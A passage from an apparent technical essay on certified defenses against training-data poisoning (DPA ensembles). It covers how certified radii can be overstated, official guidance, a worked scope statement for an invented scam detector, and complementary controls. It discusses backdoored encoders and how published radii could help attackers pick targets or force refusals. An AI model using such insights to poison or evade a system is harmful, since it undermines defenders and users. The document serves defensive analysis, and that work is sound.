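Official documents can also leave out a certificate's limits. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists DPA among the defenses against backdoors, but its one-sentence description of DPA doesn't mention that adding a trigger to an input can change DPA's answer.

The argument that published radii guide attackers is weaker for poisoning than for evasion. An evasion attacker can submit an input, look at the radius, adjust the input and try again, but a poisoner has to act before training, when the radii do not yet exist. If the developer trains a model once and never updates it, publishing its radii cannot help anyone poison it.

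Many systems do get updates, however. NIST describes incidents with Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all three, the attackers prepared their poison after the first release and relied on later updates to incorporate it. If a developer retrains every month, the radii published in March help an attacker choose a target for April. An attacker who only wants to force refusals can use the radii immediately, by submitting inputs that resemble those with small radii.

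Cullen and colleagues' advice therefore conflicts with the banking assistant that Ghitu and Wicker propose. The assistant colours each part of its output by how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter that part, with red for details the user should check by hand. The colours could help a bank employee avoid a fraudulent transfer. In a public service that retrains on user feedback, they would also show an attacker which details are easiest to change. A plain warning would reveal less than the number of examples, but it would still identify the weak outputs.

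Mangal and colleagues' main argument also applies to poisoning. A developer doesn't have to recompute a DPA radius when somebody publishes a new way to craft poisons. But the radius stops being valid when the training data changes. Attackers can also target components that the proof assumes are trustworthy, such as a pretrained encoder, and the cycle of attack and repair continues for those components.

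Mangal and colleagues' case for a minimum requirement is harder to apply to data poisoning. It is reasonable to require that nine bad examples can't overturn an important decision, but requiring a proof could rule out a DPA ensemble that has no certificate at nine changes and may still withstand fifty. Mangal and colleagues also argue that certification need not reduce accuracy. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and easy to certify, although finding it may be difficult. This argument doesn't carry over to DPA, because its accuracy falls when each base model gets less data. On ImageNet, certifying against a single change lowered accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. A developer could reasonably decide that this loss is too large and rely on attack tests and tighter control of the data instead.

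### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies ask for evidence about training data, but their guidance offers little help with stating a certified bound. NIST calls results from certified poisoning defenses encouraging and wants more research on complex models, multiple kinds of data and inputs unlike the training data. It recommends that researchers who propose a defense also try to break it, and that they measure robustness and accuracy together. It warns that published results are often impossible to compare because they use different assumptions.

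*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, is more specific about suppliers. Ideally, a company that provides a pretrained model should describe how it filtered its data and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filtering works. The buyer should review these claims before using the model. The agencies also want developers to verify and validate a model each time they add new data or user feedback. For a DPA ensemble, that would include recomputing the radii.

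The same guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a "formal certification" from suppliers of data and models, meaning a supplier's statement that its data contains nothing known to be compromised. This kind of certification involves no proof and has no radius, so a procurement officer who asks for a "certified" dataset may mean something different from a researcher who offers a certified defense.

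Standards bodies are starting to address what form the evidence should take. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems, has separate clauses on poisoning-resistance testing, acceptance criteria and documentation. The draft disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. It also lets a provider substitute another measure when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies the choice. ETSI (2026), another European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI that cover data poisoning.

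This suggests reporting a certificate together with its assumptions, the attack tests, the loss of accuracy and the date of the training data. Cullen and colleagues would also have the software checked. They recommend following OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that reviews both its code and its proofs.

### A scope statement for an invented system

Suppose a company sells a detector that labels web pages as scams or legitimate. The company divides its 200,000 labelled training pages into 50 parts by hashing each page's text and label. The 50 base classifiers all use the same downloaded text encoder. On 2,000 test pages, the detector is right 84% of the time, and its median certified radius is 9. When a page's certified radius is below 5, the detector sends the page to a human reviewer instead of labelling it.

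A careless report might make this claim:

> We have certified our scam detector against data poisoning. Even if attackers tamper with nine of our sources, we guarantee the right answer.

Almost every phrase claims more than the proof shows. "Data poisoning" includes poison in the encoder's own training data, which the proof doesn't cover. "Tampering" includes edits, and each edit counts as two changes, so nine edits count as 18. Most readers would take a "source" to be a website, but the certificate counts pages. The proof guarantees only that the label won't change, not that it is correct. Since 9 is the median, about half the test pages have no such guarantee.

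The company could defend this version:

> We tested the detector on 2,000 web pages, and it labelled 1,680 of them correctly. For 1,000 of those, no combination of up to nine changes to our labelled training pages, as we collected them on 1 March 2026, can change the label, although five changes can be enough to make the detector refuse to answer. Adding or removing a training page is one change. Editing or relabelling a page is two, so the guarantee covers up to four edits. We count pages, not websites, and more than 3,000 websites supplied ten or more pages each, so one website owner could exceed the limit. We assume that nobody tampered with the text encoder, our training code, the settings or the random seeds. The guarantee applies to each test page exactly as we tested it, not to a version that somebody alters later, for example by adding a trigger. We do not know whether the training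 pages already contained poison when we collected them.

The number of websites with ten or more pages is worth including because it puts the radius in context. Cullen and colleagues complain that users learn little about risk from a radius alone. Nine pages are 0.0045% of this dataset, but customers couldn't work out from that percentage who could change nine pages. The company can count these websites from its crawl logs.

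The full statement is too long to show beside every result. For a live page with a radius of 9, a reviewer could see a shorter version: "Adding or removing up to nine training pages would not have changed this label, assuming our encoder and training software are sound." The company could tell customers that on about half the pages it tested, a handful of bad training pages can't change the result, but the owner of a large website might be able to change it.

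### Combining the certificate with other controls

For a page with a radius of 9, the certificate protects the label only if the training set is within 9 changes of a clean one. Provenance records and access control can help establish that it is.

The NSA recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger of every change to the data, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. Suppose the scam-detection company reviews its 200,000 pages, freezes them as a reference set, and then accepts at most six unreviewed pages a month from customers. After one month, the training set is at most six changes from the reference set. For any page with a radius of 9, the detector therefore gives the same label as it would if trained on the reference set alone, even if up to three other changes went unrecorded. After two months there may be 12 unreviewed pages, which is more than the radius covers,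 so the company has to review or remove the earlier additions to keep the guarantee.

This argument starts from the reference set, which may itself contain poison. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of eight countries, warns that hashes and signatures only verify data against its source. They can't reveal changes made before publication. The NSA adds that web-crawled data often has no trusted original to compare with, and advises organisations that can't vet such data not to use it.

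Monitoring helps against attacks too large for the certificate. NIST notes that attacks meant to make a model generally unreliable usually show up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. Targeted attacks are much harder to notice because they change only a few predictions. But they may need only a few poisons, and a certificate can rule out attacks that small for the inputs it covers. The company remains exposed to a targeted attack that uses more than nine changes, which the certificate doesn't cover and monitoring will probably miss. The test data used for monitoring also needs protection because, as NCSC-NZ points out, comparing results with poisoned reference data is meaningless.

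| Gap in the certificate | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker may make more than nine changes | Limits on who can add data, and a signed ledger | Poison already in the pages when the company collected them |
| The encoder may contain a backdoor | A hash check against the original release, a list of the encoder's data sources, and the supplier's written assurance | Poison the supplier doesn't know about |
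| Someone may alter the training code | Code review and independent retraining | A backdoor that the reviewers miss and both parties run |
| A large attack may make the detector unreliable | Accuracy monitoring on protected test data | Attacks on a few chosen pages |
| The detector may refuse to answer | Human review with spare capacity | More refusals than the reviewers can handle |

If a targeted attack succeeds and somebody notices the wrong label, the company can use what NIST calls poison forensics to trace the attack back to the training examples responsible. DPA makes this easier. If 21 of the 50 base models voted for the wrong label, investigators can start with the 21 parts of the dataset those models were trained on, and the ledger shows who supplied the suspicious pages. This is less helpful if the attacker spread poison across every part.

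Some controls can break the certificate's proof. NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites, which forces an attacker to poison many sites. But if the developer partitions the data by website, removing the pair from one site could put it below the threshold, and the filter would then delete the copies in other partitions. One changed site would then affect several base models. Anomaly detection and deduplication, which NSA also recommends, can cause the same problem if the developer runs them across the whole dataset.

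### When to withhold a certificate

The developer should not report a radius if an assumption of the proof has failed. For example, if the base models share normalization constants computed from all the data, the certified radius is zero, and calling it "approximately 9" would be false. The developer should also not report a radius after retraining until they have recomputed the votes.

A valid certificate can still be misleading if the expected attacker falls outside its threat model. Scammers are the people most likely to poison a scam detector, and they can easily publish more than nine pages. The company should therefore leave the nine-page radius out of its advertising and put it in the technical documentation, where it supports a narrower claim about stray labelling errors or a few malicious submissions. To make a claim about scammers, the company would need a certificate with a radius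 measured in domains and at least as large as the number a scammer could afford. Even then, the company should make no public security claim if it can't establish where the encoder came from.

Lack of space can also be a reason to withhold a claim. A "certified" badge on a product page has no room for the counting unit or the assumptions, so customers will decide for themselves what it means. If the company can't link the badge to the full statement, it should drop the badge.

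A developer shouldn't withhold individual radii to hide a weak result. Cullen and colleagues warn that privacy guarantees can become advertising when companies disclose too little about them, and they fear the same for robustness guarantees. An auditor should see every radius. The public report can give certified accuracy for each class at several budgets, which shows how strong the defense is without identifying the easiest targets.
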